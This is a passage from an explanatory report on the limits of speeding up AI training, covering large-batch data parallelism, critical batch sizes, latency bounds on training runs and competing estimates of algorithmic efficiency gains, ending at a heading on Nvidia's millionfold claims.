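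The 1,400-fold figure somewhat overstates the speedup, because the fast run's final accuracy was 1.3 percentage points lower than the slow run's. (Most of this gap is missing from the Fujitsu paper's table, which lists the 29-hour run at 75.3%, the accuracy reported in the original ResNet paper.) The slow run would have needed less time to reach only 75%. Reaching MLPerf's 74.9% target takes about 64 epochs at moderate batch sizes. With that many epochs, the slow run would have taken about 21 hours, and the speedup would be about 1,000-fold.

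Amdahl's law had also started to limit further speedups. The log of the 74.7-second run shows six seconds of preparation before the first training step. Six seconds would be negligible in a 29-hour run, but they are 8% of this one, so even infinitely fast training would have made it only 12 times shorter. Fujitsu had already shortened the preparation by having every process generate the same random starting parameters from a shared seed. Normally, one process generates them and sends them to all the others.

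### Data parallelism

All of these runs used data parallelism. Every GPU holds a full copy of the network and processes its own share of each batch, which was 32 images in the Facebook runs. The GPUs then add up their gradients, an operation called an all-reduce, so that all the copies take the same step and stay identical. With 32 times as many GPUs, the batch is 32 times larger and an epoch takes 1/32 as many steps.

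ResNet-50 has about 25 million parameters, so its gradient takes up 100 megabytes. Adding up the GPUs' gradients with an all-reduce moves roughly twice that amount through each server's connection at every step. Goyal and colleagues overlapped most of this transfer with the gradient calculation, which runs backwards from the last layer to the first. The GPUs can start adding up the last layers' gradients while they are still calculating those of the earlier layers. The backward pass takes about 120 milliseconds, and moving 200 megabytes in that time requires about 13 gigabits per second, while each connection could carry 50. As a result, a step took only 12% longer when the batch and the number of GPUs grew 44-fold.

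### Learning rates and warm-up

A run with 1/32 as many steps has to make 32 times as much progress per step. How far each step moves the parameters along the gradient depends on a multiplier called the learning rate. Goyal and colleagues' rule was to multiply the learning rate by k when the batch grows by a factor of k. The reasoning is that k small steps move the parameters by the learning rate times the sum of k gradients. If the gradient barely changes over those steps, one step on the combined batch with k times the learning rate ends up in nearly the same place.

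With batches of 8,192 and the old learning rate, the network got 41.7% of the test images wrong. Multiplying the rate by 32, as the rule requires, reduced the error to 23.7%. Multiplying it by the square root of 32, as an older theory suggested, reduced it to 26.2%.

The assumption behind the rule fails at the start of training, when the network and its gradient change quickly. Warm-up addresses this by starting with a low learning rate and raising it gradually, here over the first five epochs. Without warm-up, the error was 24.8%. Holding the rate low for five epochs and then jumping to the full value was even worse, at 25.9%.

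With these two tricks, accuracy held steady for batches of up to about 8,000 images. At 16,000 the error rose by a percentage point, and beyond 65,000 training broke down. The later records needed further methods. Fujitsu used layer-wise adaptive rate scaling, which gives each layer its own learning rate based on the size of its weights and gradients, and label smoothing, which trains the network towards slightly less than full certainty. It also tried many schedules for lowering the learning rate. Even so, training missed the 74.9% target with batches larger than 81,920, the size at which an epoch is only 16 steps.

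### The critical batch size

A gradient computed from a batch is an estimate of the gradient over all the data, much as an opinion poll is an estimate of what a country thinks. When the batch is tiny, the estimate is mostly noise, and doubling the batch helps a lot. Doubling a batch that is already huge wastes computation because the estimate stays almost the same.

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, turned this into a formula. Let G be the true gradient, H the curvature of the loss (how fast the gradient changes from place to place), Σ the variation in the gradient from one example to the next, and B the batch size. After one step with learning rate ε, the expected loss is

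**L − ε|G|² + ½ε² × (GᵀHG + tr(HΣ)/B)**

The middle term is the progress made by going downhill. The last term is the penalty for overshooting, and the noise in a small batch makes it larger. Choosing the ε that minimises the whole expression gives the best learning rate and the largest possible improvement per step:

**best ε = ε_max / (1 + B_noise/B)**

**improvement = maximum improvement / (1 + B_noise/B)**

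B_noise, which equals tr(HΣ)/(GᵀHG), is the batch size at which noise and signal are about equally strong. When B is far below B_noise, the best learning rate grows in proportion to B, which is the Facebook rule. Above B_noise, the best learning rate levels off, which would explain why the rule fails for very large batches.

If noise cuts the progress of each step by some factor, a run needs that many times more steps. Averaged over a run, the number of steps S and the number of examples E needed to reach a given result are

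**S = S_min × (1 + B_crit/B)**

**E = E_min × (1 + B/B_crit)**

The second line follows from the first, since E is S times B. B_crit is the critical batch size, which should be close to the average of B_noise over the run. S_min is the number of steps with an infinitely large batch, and E_min is the number of examples with a very small batch.

| Batch size | Steps, relative to the minimum | Examples, relative to the minimum |
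|---|---|---|
| 1/100 of critical | 101 | 1.01 |
| 1/10 of critical | 11 | 1.1 |
| Critical | 2 | 2 |
| 10 times critical | 1.1 | 11 |
| 100 times critical | 1.01 | 101 |

Raising the batch size from one hundredth of the critical size to the critical size cuts the number of steps about 50-fold, from 101 times the minimum to twice the minimum, for about twice the compute. Larger batches can cut the steps by at most another factor of two, and getting most of that takes more than five times the compute used at the critical size. In general, a developer who starts from a batch size B₀ can cut the steps by at most a factor of 1 + B_crit/B₀. Data parallelism therefore gives large speedups only to developers who start with small batches.

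The derivation assumes a perfectly tuned learning rate and looks only one step ahead, and McCandlish and colleagues acknowledge that it makes "many unfounded assumptions". But when they trained networks at many batch sizes on a range of tasks, the trade-off curve fitted most of them very well. The critical batch size ranged from about 20 images, for a network that compresses pictures of house numbers, to at least 10 million observations for the computer game Dota 2, where many simulated games run in parallel. Harder tasks tend to have larger critical batch sizes because their examples have less in common.

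McCandlish and colleagues put the critical batch size for ResNet-50 on ImageNet at about 15,000 images. Increasing the batch from 256 images to that size allows about 60 times fewer steps, but Fujitsu's run took 312 times fewer, partly because Fujitsu accepted a lower accuracy. Better methods probably explain the rest, since McCandlish and colleagues had not used layer-wise learning rates and note that other teams had trained with 64,000 images per batch without losing efficiency. Better training methods can therefore raise the critical batch size.

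### Larger batches for language models

For language models, batch sizes are usually counted in tokens, and the critical size grows with the amount of training data. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, trained models with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters on web text. When they made the model bigger but kept the data at 3.07 billion tokens, the critical size barely moved. When they kept the model the same and trained it on more data, the critical size rose. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, a 2025 paper that uses their fit, writes it as

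**B_crit ≈ 22.9 × D^0.47**

where D is the number of training tokens. For 152 billion tokens this comes to about 4 million tokens per batch. Ten times as much data raises the critical size about threefold, so the number of steps still grows about 3.4-fold. A bigger job can keep more chips busy at once, but it also has more steps that must happen one after another.

Zhang and colleagues define the critical batch size as the point where training needs 20% more data than it would with small batches, while McCandlish's is the point where it needs twice as much. By the formula above, the 20% point comes at roughly a fifth of McCandlish's batch size, so the two papers' critical sizes aren't directly comparable.

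Goyal and colleagues got a different result with photographs. When they repeated their experiment with a version of ImageNet about five times as large, the biggest usable batch stayed at around 8,000. The two findings may well be compatible, because Goyal's team went through the images 90 times and measured the final accuracy, while Zhang's team trained on each token once and counted the steps needed to reach a target.

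The critical size also changes during training. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) took saved copies of the language model OLMo from different points in its training and continued each with several batch sizes for 2 billion tokens. They looked for the largest batch that did no worse than the smaller ones, within a small tolerance. This size was near zero at the start, rose quickly, and levelled off at around 17 million tokens. The curve was much the same for models of 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. So they trained the 1-billion-parameter model with a small batch at first and doubled it twice during the run. The model reached a slightly better loss in 43% fewer steps, a 1.75-fold reduction.

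Merrill and colleagues also tested the shortcut of estimating the critical batch size from gradient noise, and the estimate was several orders of magnitude too low. The theory behind the shortcut assumes plain gradient descent, but language models are usually trained with Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each parameter.

The trade-off curve has held up better, because researchers can fit it directly to training runs. *Scaling Laws for Behavioral Foundation Models over User Event Sequences* (2026) fits it for models that learn from records of user behavior. The paper reports a critical batch size of about 570 for the loss, but only about a third of that for measures of how well the model ranks its top recommendations. A developer who cares about ranking would therefore stop benefiting from more parallelism sooner.

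*Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) suggests that batches can be larger than Zhang's fit implies. In training runs of 10.4 billion tokens, raising the batch size from 256,000 to 2 million tokens changed the best achievable loss by at most 0.004, whereas Zhang's fit puts the critical batch size for that much data at about 1.2 million. The best learning rate grew as the batch size to the power 0.56, much closer to the square-root rule that failed on ImageNet than to Facebook's linear rule.

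Very small batches aren't always best either. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) distinguishes the critical batch size from the optimal one, which gives the best final model. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) proposes a formula for the loss that allows for both an optimal batch size above one and the slowdown past the critical size. Some older formulas imply that a batch of one example is always optimal.

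### Splitting the model itself

Data parallelism in its simple form needs a full copy of the network on every GPU, and large language models don't fit on one. Developers therefore combine it with three other methods:

- Tensor parallelism cuts up each layer's matrices, so that several chips share every multiplication.
- Pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different chips and passes the data along as on an assembly line.
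- Expert parallelism applies to models that send each token through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts, and places those experts on different chips.

In a pipeline, the later chips sit idle until the first piece of a batch reaches them. With N stages and a batch cut into m pieces, the idle share in a simple schedule is (N − 1)/(N − 1 + m). For 8 stages, that is 47% with 8 pieces and 10% with 64. More complex schedules can remove nearly all of the idle time, but they also need many pieces. Chips work inefficiently on pieces that are too small, so pipelines also need large batches.

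MLPerf gives an idea of how many chips can now work together on one run. MLCommons (2026), the consortium that runs the contest, released version 6.0 of its training results in June. Nvidia reports 2.02 minutes for DeepSeek-V3, a language model with 671 billion parameters, and 7.07 minutes for the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Both runs used 8,192 GPUs. Nvidia's results table lists the GB300 as the chip for the DeepSeek-V3 run, but its *MLPerf Benchmarks* page lists the GB200, which is up to 1.6 times slower at the same scale.

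Training such a model in full takes far longer than these times, because the contest's quality targets for these tasks need little training. The DeepSeek-V3 run used about 276 GPU-hours, while the first stage of Beam's training took about 3.2 million GPU-hours. Nvidia's table is good evidence that 8,192 GPUs can work together on a two-minute run, but it lists only one cluster size per task, so it doesn't show how much time the last few thousand GPUs saved.

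### The time it takes to move data

When a developer spreads the same model and batch over more chips, each chip works on smaller blocks of numbers. If each chip multiplies square blocks with side n, its arithmetic grows with n³ but the data it has to fetch or exchange grows only with n², so halving the side leaves an eighth of the arithmetic and a quarter of the data. As the blocks shrink, the chips eventually spend more time waiting for data than calculating. For data fetched from its own memory, an H100 working in 8 bits reaches that point when the blocks are about 900 numbers wide.

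Adding chips beyond that point still shortens the run, but utilisation falls. Latency is a harder limit, because a network's layers have to run in order, and so do the steps of training. However small the task, a GPU needs a few microseconds to start and finish a matrix multiplication, and a message between GPUs takes a few microseconds more.

*Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) calculates these limits for a three-month training run. It assumes H100s, a network of 100 layers with two matrix multiplications each, batches of about 4 million tokens, 20 training tokens per parameter, and 9 microseconds of unavoidable delay per multiplication.

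Latency limits how large a training run can be completed in three months, regardless of the number of chips. Each training step requires 200 sequential multiplications to produce an output and another 200 to compute the gradient. At 9 microseconds each, a step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, so three months allow about 2.2 billion steps. At 4 million tokens per step, that is 8.8 × 10¹⁵ tokens, enough for a model with 4.4 × 10¹⁴ parameters. Under these assumptions, the formula C ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens gives a maximum of about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP for the run.

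Utilisation starts to fall much earlier. In the paper's simulations, it drops below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain when a training run reaches about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, roughly 6,000 times the first stage of Beam's training. In 2024 Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expected the largest runs to reach that size in about three years if they kept growing at the same rate.

For a fixed job, the same delays set a minimum training time. With 100 layers and 4 million tokens per batch, a run on 23.8 trillion tokens, the number used in Beam's first stage, would take at least about six hours. Beam's took 21.9 days, so extra chips could make such a run at most about 90 times faster. If the batch could grow to the 17 million tokens at which Merrill's curve levelled off, the minimum would be about an hour and a half, or 370 times faster. These rough figures are based on the paper's network rather than Beam's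 design, but they suggest that more chips alone won't make today's large training runs a thousand times faster.

### Ways around the limits

Faster connections would help. In the paper's baseline, NVLink, Nvidia's fast link between GPUs, joins only the eight GPUs in one server, and a slower network joins the servers. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated several improvements:

| Assumption | Compute at which utilisation starts to fall (FLOP) |
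|---|---|
| H100 servers as sold | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| All delays ten times shorter | 1 × 10²⁹ |
| NVLink speeds between all GPUs | 4 × 10²⁹ |
| Both | 5 × 10³¹ |
| Original hardware, but batches grow much faster with compute | 3 × 10³³ |

They think the tenfold cut in delays is about the most possible without a very different technology. Nvidia has since moved towards what the third row describes, with racks that connect 72 GPUs by NVLink.

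Bigger batches would help most, because the largest feasible run grows with the square of the batch size divided by the number of layers. The baseline assumes that the critical batch grows as compute to the power 1/6. The last row uses a power of 0.33, which DeepSeek reported for its own models and which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph call rather optimistic. Zhang's fit gives a power of about 0.24 if training data grows with the square root of compute, as the 20-tokens-per-parameter rule implies. That would push the threshold well past the baseline but leave it far short of 3 × 10³³.

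Wider models with fewer layers would also shorten the chain of steps, though the paper reports finding little research on how much this would reduce performance. Second-order methods, which use the curvature of the loss as well as its slope, might allow much larger batches, but nobody has shown that they are practical for the largest models.

The paper gives its estimates a margin of error of one or two orders of magnitude, and they lean optimistic because they assume GPUs never fail. Cost may limit training runs before physics does. At September 2024 rental prices, a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would have cost more than a trillion dollars.

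## The estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient

Better algorithms shorten training by lowering C, the amount of arithmetic it takes. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known estimate of that gain. It estimates that between 2014 and 2023, better algorithms improved language models as much as 22,000 times more compute would have, or about threefold a year. Some later papers spread the same figure over 2012 to 2023, the full span of the data, which makes it about 2.5-fold a year.

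The 22,000-fold figure comes from a statistical model's estimate of the growth rate, compounded over about nine years. Nobody has found a difference that large by training an old and a new kind of model to the same score. Researchers who tried to reproduce the figure by combining the gains from individual inventions could at first account for less than 100-fold.

### The 44-fold gain in image classification

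An earlier estimate is based on actual training runs. In 2020, Hernandez and Brown re-implemented popular image classifiers and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, the best network of 2012. By 2019, matching AlexNet took 44 times less compute, an efficiency gain of about 1.7-fold a year.

This kind of measurement depends heavily on the accuracy target. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) compared several. The compute needed for 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 88% halved every 0.67 months, which would be a gain of more than 200,000-fold per year. Presumably very few networks had reached 88%, so one or two results could determine the estimated rate.

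### A growth rate from published results

Ho's team wanted a rate that didn't hang on one target. They collected results for about 230 language models, all tested on Wikipedia articles or on the Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. The score was the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. Lower is better. They started from a formula that earlier experiments had established for Transformers, the design behind today's language models:

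**loss = E + A / parameters^α + B / tokens^β**

E is the part of the loss that no model can avoid, because text is never fully predictable. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow.

The team then assumed that better algorithms act like extra parameters and extra data, with multipliers that grow by a fixed percentage each year. Under this assumption, a model from 2020 behaves like a somewhat larger model from 2015. The team searched for the growth rates that best reproduced the published losses. Because training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, the two growth rates add up to one rate for compute.

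In the team's preferred version, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Pooling the ten best versions gave a halving time of 7.8 months, or a 2.9-fold gain a year, which compounds to 22,000-fold in a little over nine years. Compounding also magnifies the uncertainty, so over nine years the preferred version's interval runs from a gain of about 200-fold to one of well over 10 million-fold.

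Ho and colleagues call the 22,000 figure a naive extrapolation and note that their data contain no gain of even 10,000-fold. The data could hardly have shown one, since nobody trained enormous models with the methods of 2014. They also warn that some inventions may help only in large models, and that older designs can be more efficient at small scale. Even if the figure is right, algorithms contributed less than physical compute, which grew about a millionfold over the same period and, by the team's estimate, explains 60–95% of the improvement.

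### Taking a modern model apart

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (November 2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to identify the inventions behind the estimated 22,000-fold gain. The figures here are from the paper's revised version.

The researchers began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a system to see how much it contributed. They took a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced individual components with older ones, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss.

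| Newer choice | Older choice | Gain in compute |
|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU activation (the non-linear step in each layer) | GeLU activation | 1.17× |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44× |
| Rescaling numbers before each block | Rescaling them afterwards | 1.87× |
| AdamW optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into steps) | Plain gradient descent with momentum | 1.67× |
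| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Other common schedules | under 1.05× |

None of these gains reaches a factor of two, and they don't multiply when combined. Multiplying the individual gains from four of the changes gives 3.55-fold, but when the team reversed all four at once, they measured a combined gain of 1.33-fold.

The same happened over a longer stretch of history. Before Transformers, the leading language models were LSTMs, which read text one token at a time and carry a running summary forward. Multiplying the separate gains predicted that a modern Transformer would need 21.7 times less compute than an LSTM. The measured figure was 7.9. (Reading the gains off individual training runs instead of fitted curves gives 2.7 and 5.9 instead of 1.33 and 7.9, so the shortfall is real but its size is uncertain.)

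Gundlach's team explains the shortfall with an analogy to cars. A Model T engine would probably run worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because the parts around it don't fit. Someone who tests each modern part by swapping in an old one will therefore overrate every part. This is a good reason to distrust any large speedup calculated by multiplying the results of separate papers.

Some inventions were too hard to test at this size, so the team took estimates from other papers: 3-fold for better data, 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into tokens, and 2-fold for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network. With these included, the total is about 76-fold, or about 1/290 of 22,000.

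### Gains that grow with compute

The team argues that the missing factor comes from Transformers, whose advantage over LSTMs depends on how much compute is used to train them. They trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million, tuning the learning rate for each family. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times less to reach 4.4, a better loss that takes more training.

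Two power laws show why. After subtracting the unavoidable part of the loss, which the team put at 1.9, the best results for each design follow

**LSTM: remaining loss = 39.7 × C^−0.067**

**Transformer: remaining loss = 86.2 × C^−0.093**

where C is training compute in FLOP. The Transformer's exponent is larger, so its loss falls faster as compute grows. To find the gain, take a Transformer trained with compute C and ask how much compute an LSTM would need for the same loss. Setting the two expressions equal and solving gives

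**gain = (39.7 / 86.2)^(1/0.067) × C^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ 0.0000094 × C^0.39**

Every tenfold increase in compute raises the gain about 2.4-fold because the two exponents differ. If they were equal, the power of C would be zero and the gain would be the same at every scale.

| Compute used by the Transformer (FLOP) | Gain over an LSTM |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 6× |
| 10¹⁶ | 15× |
| 10¹⁸ | 90× |
| 10²⁰ | 540× |
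| 10²² | 3,200× |

How much more efficient a Transformer is depends on the amount of compute. The single figure usually given for a compute-equivalent gain is one row of this table. The published exponents are rounded, so the last row could be off by a factor of two or more.

The choice of baseline matters just as much. Gundlach and colleagues consider a developer who trains mixture-of-experts Transformers with more compute each year and changes nothing else. The developer's algorithms appear to improve by about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but they stay exactly twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers. Measured algorithmic efficiency can therefore grow at a steady exponential rate even when nobody invents a better algorithm.

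Most of the other changes had little effect on the exponent. A Transformer with four of its newer components reverted had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern Transformer's 0.093, and switching the optimiser also made little difference.

### Where the reconstructed 3,360 comes from

To compare their results with the 22,000-fold estimate, the team extended the power laws to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023.

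| Change | Gain at 2023 compute |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to Transformers | 352× |
| Rebalancing model size and data | 3.7× |
| Everything else, including mixture of experts | 2.6× |
| Total | 3,360× |

The second row is about how to divide a compute budget between model size and training data. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any increase in compute into a bigger model, with parameters growing as compute to the power 0.73 and data as compute to the power 0.27. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained a model called Chinchilla, found that the two should grow about equally. The efficiency lost by following the older advice grows with compute, so this gain also depends on scale. The figure of 3.7 is based on the assumption that developers followed that advice, and Gundlach's team acknowledges that for many models nobody knows whether they did.

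These two changes make up 88% of the reconstructed gain on a logarithmic scale, where a factor of 100 counts twice as much as a factor of 10. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. Better data and tokenisers, which the team left out because their effects were too uncertain, could account for much of the difference.

The reconstruction depends on extrapolating far beyond the experiments. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 2023 figure lies about five orders of magnitude beyond them. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, while Beam has 501 billion. Over such a distance, small changes in slope greatly affect the total. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller, the total would be 485 instead of 3,360, and if it were 25% larger, the total would be 35,860. According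 to Epoch AI, the earlier version of the paper extended the lines to 10²³ FLOP and arrived at more than 20,000.

The LSTM could also be a weak baseline. Researchers have spent years learning to scale Transformers but very little time on LSTMs, and the team says a more thorough search for good settings might improve the LSTM's curve. Such a search would be very expensive for large models, and hardly anyone has a reason to pay for it.

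So the 352 is a rough guess. The growth from 7.9 to 29 is much firmer, because it lies within the range the team measured. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, by a team at the University of Chicago, reaches a similar conclusion from the literature and some small tests. It reports that the largest past algorithmic advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate.

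*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) goes further and says that Gundlach's team shows "conclusively" that most progress has favoured large scales. That seems too strong for experiments on such small models. But the paper has a useful extreme case:

**capability = min(A, T) × T**

Here A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms raise capability until A reaches T, and then have no further effect until somebody adds compute. If capability worked this way, better algorithms alone couldn't produce the same model in a thousandth of the time.

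For small models trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP, Gundlach's team estimates that a decade of new algorithms gave only about a 20-fold gain in efficiency, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would give in the same time.

### Three, six or sixty times a year

Estimates of the current rate differ by more than a factor of ten, partly because they measure different things.

The 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues covers only pre-training, the first and usually longest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. It therefore misses later stages such as reinforcement learning. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replaced the loss with scores on 38 tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding. Most tests are useful for only a year or two before models score close to 100%, so the team put 179 models and all the tests on a single scale. The formula is

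**expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))**

where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50%. The team then estimated how much of the rise in capability came from compute and credited the rest to better software.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) addresses the simpler question of how quickly the compute needed to match a given score falls once some model has reached it. The post is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI. For each score level, the post draws a line through the models that set a new low for training compute.

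| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Compute for a fixed loss in pre-training, 2012–2023 | about 3× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Compute for a fixed capability across many tests | about 6× (range 1× to 50×) |
| MIRI, 2025 | Lowest compute so far for a fixed test score, 2023–2025 | 16× to 60× |

The 16 is the median over the score levels, and the 60 is a weighted average. Estimates for individual levels ranged from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. One cause of this spread is that the first model to reach a level may have used far more compute than it needed. In February 2025 xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach a score of 45. About a week later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with an estimated tenth or so of the compute, though training had not become ten times more efficient in that week. Removing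 Grok 3 and one other suspect model lowers the average from about 60 to 44 and leaves the median at 16.

The full post, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, also checks one pair of models by hand. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after the company's Qwen2.5-72B, outperformed it, and took about a tenth of the compute to train. This supports a fast rate of progress, but the newer model also generates long reasoning before it answers, so it needs extra compute each time somebody uses it. That offsets part of the reduction in training compute, and the analysis doesn't count it.

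Catching up is also easier than leading, because developers can train a small model on the output of a large one, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capability of the language model BERT for 3% of the training compute, though somebody had to train BERT first. Catch-up progress is a speedup under the strict definition, but it doesn't mean that the next record-breaking model will take 16 times less compute to train.

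The post estimates catch-up progress at 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. In an appendix to their 2025 paper, Ho and colleagues tried much the same method and got a median of about 10-fold, with values from 2 to 400, but they considered the method quite unreliable. Their preferred method also relies on little data, since they estimated the effect of compute from only 12 models, all from Meta's Llama families.

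### Selection bias in the threefold rate

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, questions even the lowest of the three. The 2024 model assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms in any given year. But some are ahead, and a developer's algorithms affect how much compute and data it chooses to use.

If developers with weak algorithms make up for them with more data, large data sets will often go with mediocre models in the published results, and data will look less useful than it is. The statistical model will then attribute too much of the improvement in language models to the passage of time, which stands for better algorithms, and so overestimate algorithmic progress. If the developers with the best algorithms also use the most data, it will underestimate progress. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% a year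 was estimated at 93% in a case of the first kind and 16.5% in a case of the second.

Some evidence suggests the estimate is too high. Experiments that hold the algorithms fixed find that loss falls with data raised to the power of about 0.37, whereas the 2024 paper's fit gives an exponent of about 0.04. Calculating the rate of progress involves dividing by this exponent, so the estimated rate could be about nine times too high. Because rates compound, applying that correction to the entire estimate would reduce 22,000-fold to about threefold. However, Whitfill's calculation covers only data, and he calls it very much a first pass. Ho's team had already noticed the gap between the exponents and attributed it to the scale of the models in their data.

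Anson Ho, first author on both papers, has since called Whitfill's argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". His best guess in Epoch AI's review is still that efficiency grows about 10-fold a year for all of training, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. He suspects that much of this growth comes from better data. At 10-fold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of 2019, and he doesn't think the differences in design can account for that. He isn't sure that adding better data accounts for it either, because some studies try to leave out distilled models and still find fast progress.

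None of these rates is reliable enough to compound over a decade. Most of the evidence for recent models fits a gain of several-fold a year, but that evidence is poor. The rate is clearly lower for a small model with fixed data.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

A public contest avoids many of these problems because everyone works on the same task with the same hardware. In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants use eight H100 chips to train a small language model on a fixed collection of web text until its loss falls to 3.28. The model is about the size of the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. Only the training time counts toward the score, and anyone can inspect the code behind each record.

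METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reviewed all 77 records from May 2024 to March 2026. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes the slower progress in the middle of that period.

| Date | Time | Main steps |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | Baseline by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy |
| January 2025 | About 3 minutes | Muon optimiser, rotary encoding, faster attention software, 8-bit arithmetic in the last layer |
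| Autumn 2025 | 2 minutes 20 seconds | Many small refinements |
| March 2026 | 1.43 minutes | New forms of attention and word-pair lookup, growing batch sizes, faster kernels |

The total gain by March 2026 was 31-fold. In June, Wang (2026) announced on X that the company Recursive had cut the record from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds, which would make the gain 35-fold.

Muon, the most original of the main steps, came early. Contestants invented it for the speedrun, and it adjusts each update to a weight matrix so that a few directions don't dominate. Developers later used it for much larger models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. But most of the gain came from more ordinary work. By METR's count, ideas that contestants imported directly from elsewhere sped up training by a factor of 6.7, ideas they adapted by 3.0, and ideas they invented by 1.6. One record improved the time by 30% mainly by switching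 to a new software library.

The annual rate depends on the start date. A 31-fold gain in 22 months is about 6.5-fold a year, but many of the early records applied techniques that researchers had already published since GPT-2 came out in 2019. In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Gundlach counts from 2019 and gets a gain in arithmetic efficiency of about 1.6-fold a year. His scaling experiments imply nearly the same rate, 1.58-fold, for models of this size.

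Gundlach also estimated how much arithmetic each record took. Nearly all of the time saved came from needing fewer FLOP, and other software improvements added only about 10%. The baseline already used well-optimised code, so there was little room to improve utilisation. The speedrun is therefore a rare case in which training time fell almost in proportion to C.

The contest's main weakness is that its model is small. When contestants applied the same methods to a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the gains were similar but slightly smaller, so the speedrun shows no advantage that grows with scale, as that of Transformers over LSTMs does. The contest's founder, Keller Jordan, has said that some of the tricks are unlikely to work in larger models. Contestants have also had two years to fit their methods to one data set and one target. The recorded time includes some data loading and chip preparation,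 which take a fixed amount of time and so make up a growing share of each new record, as Amdahl's law predicts.

The contest also fixes the data set, so it doesn't measure the gain from better data. Karpathy matched the smallest GPT-2 on a test of common sense using less than 10 billion tokens of newer text, and Gundlach estimates that the original model was trained on about ten times as many. Gundlach thinks most of that reduction came from using the data better, for instance by not repeating it many times, and estimates that data quality alone accounts for a factor of 2 to 4.

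Gundlach considers it entirely possible for the contest to go several orders of magnitude further if the rules allow larger design changes. No formula like Landauer's bound sets a minimum for C, and the main evidence that this much improvement is possible comes from the human brain.

### Optimisers under equal tuning

Claimed speedups often come from new optimisers, because a developer can often swap one in without changing the model or the data. The standard optimiser for language models is AdamW, a variant of Adam. The performance of both AdamW and its proposed replacements depends strongly on settings such as the learning rate, so a poorly tuned AdamW is a weak baseline.

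*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen et al., 2025) compared optimisers after carefully tuning each one. The other optimisers' advantage over AdamW was smaller than their inventors had claimed, and it shrank as the models grew. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, by contrast, grew with model size, so a test on small models can either overstate or understate a gain.

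Tuning can also narrow the gap between an old method and a newer one. For years researchers considered plain gradient descent far worse than Adam for Transformers, but Gundlach's team cites a 2025 study in which the right batch size and momentum made the difference very small. When the team used the momentum that study recommends, they still measured a 1.67-fold advantage for AdamW. They also found it nearly impossible to train a large Transformer by plain gradient descent with batches of more than 128 sequences. Small batches limit how many chips can share the work.

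## Nvidia's claim of a millionfold gain every decade

Dally's thousandfold gain was for a single chip. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2022 that the past decade had brought a millionfold improvement, and in 2023 that the next decade would bring another. But the quantity he says has improved varies from speech to speech, and only some versions of the claim are about speed.

### What Huang has said since 2022

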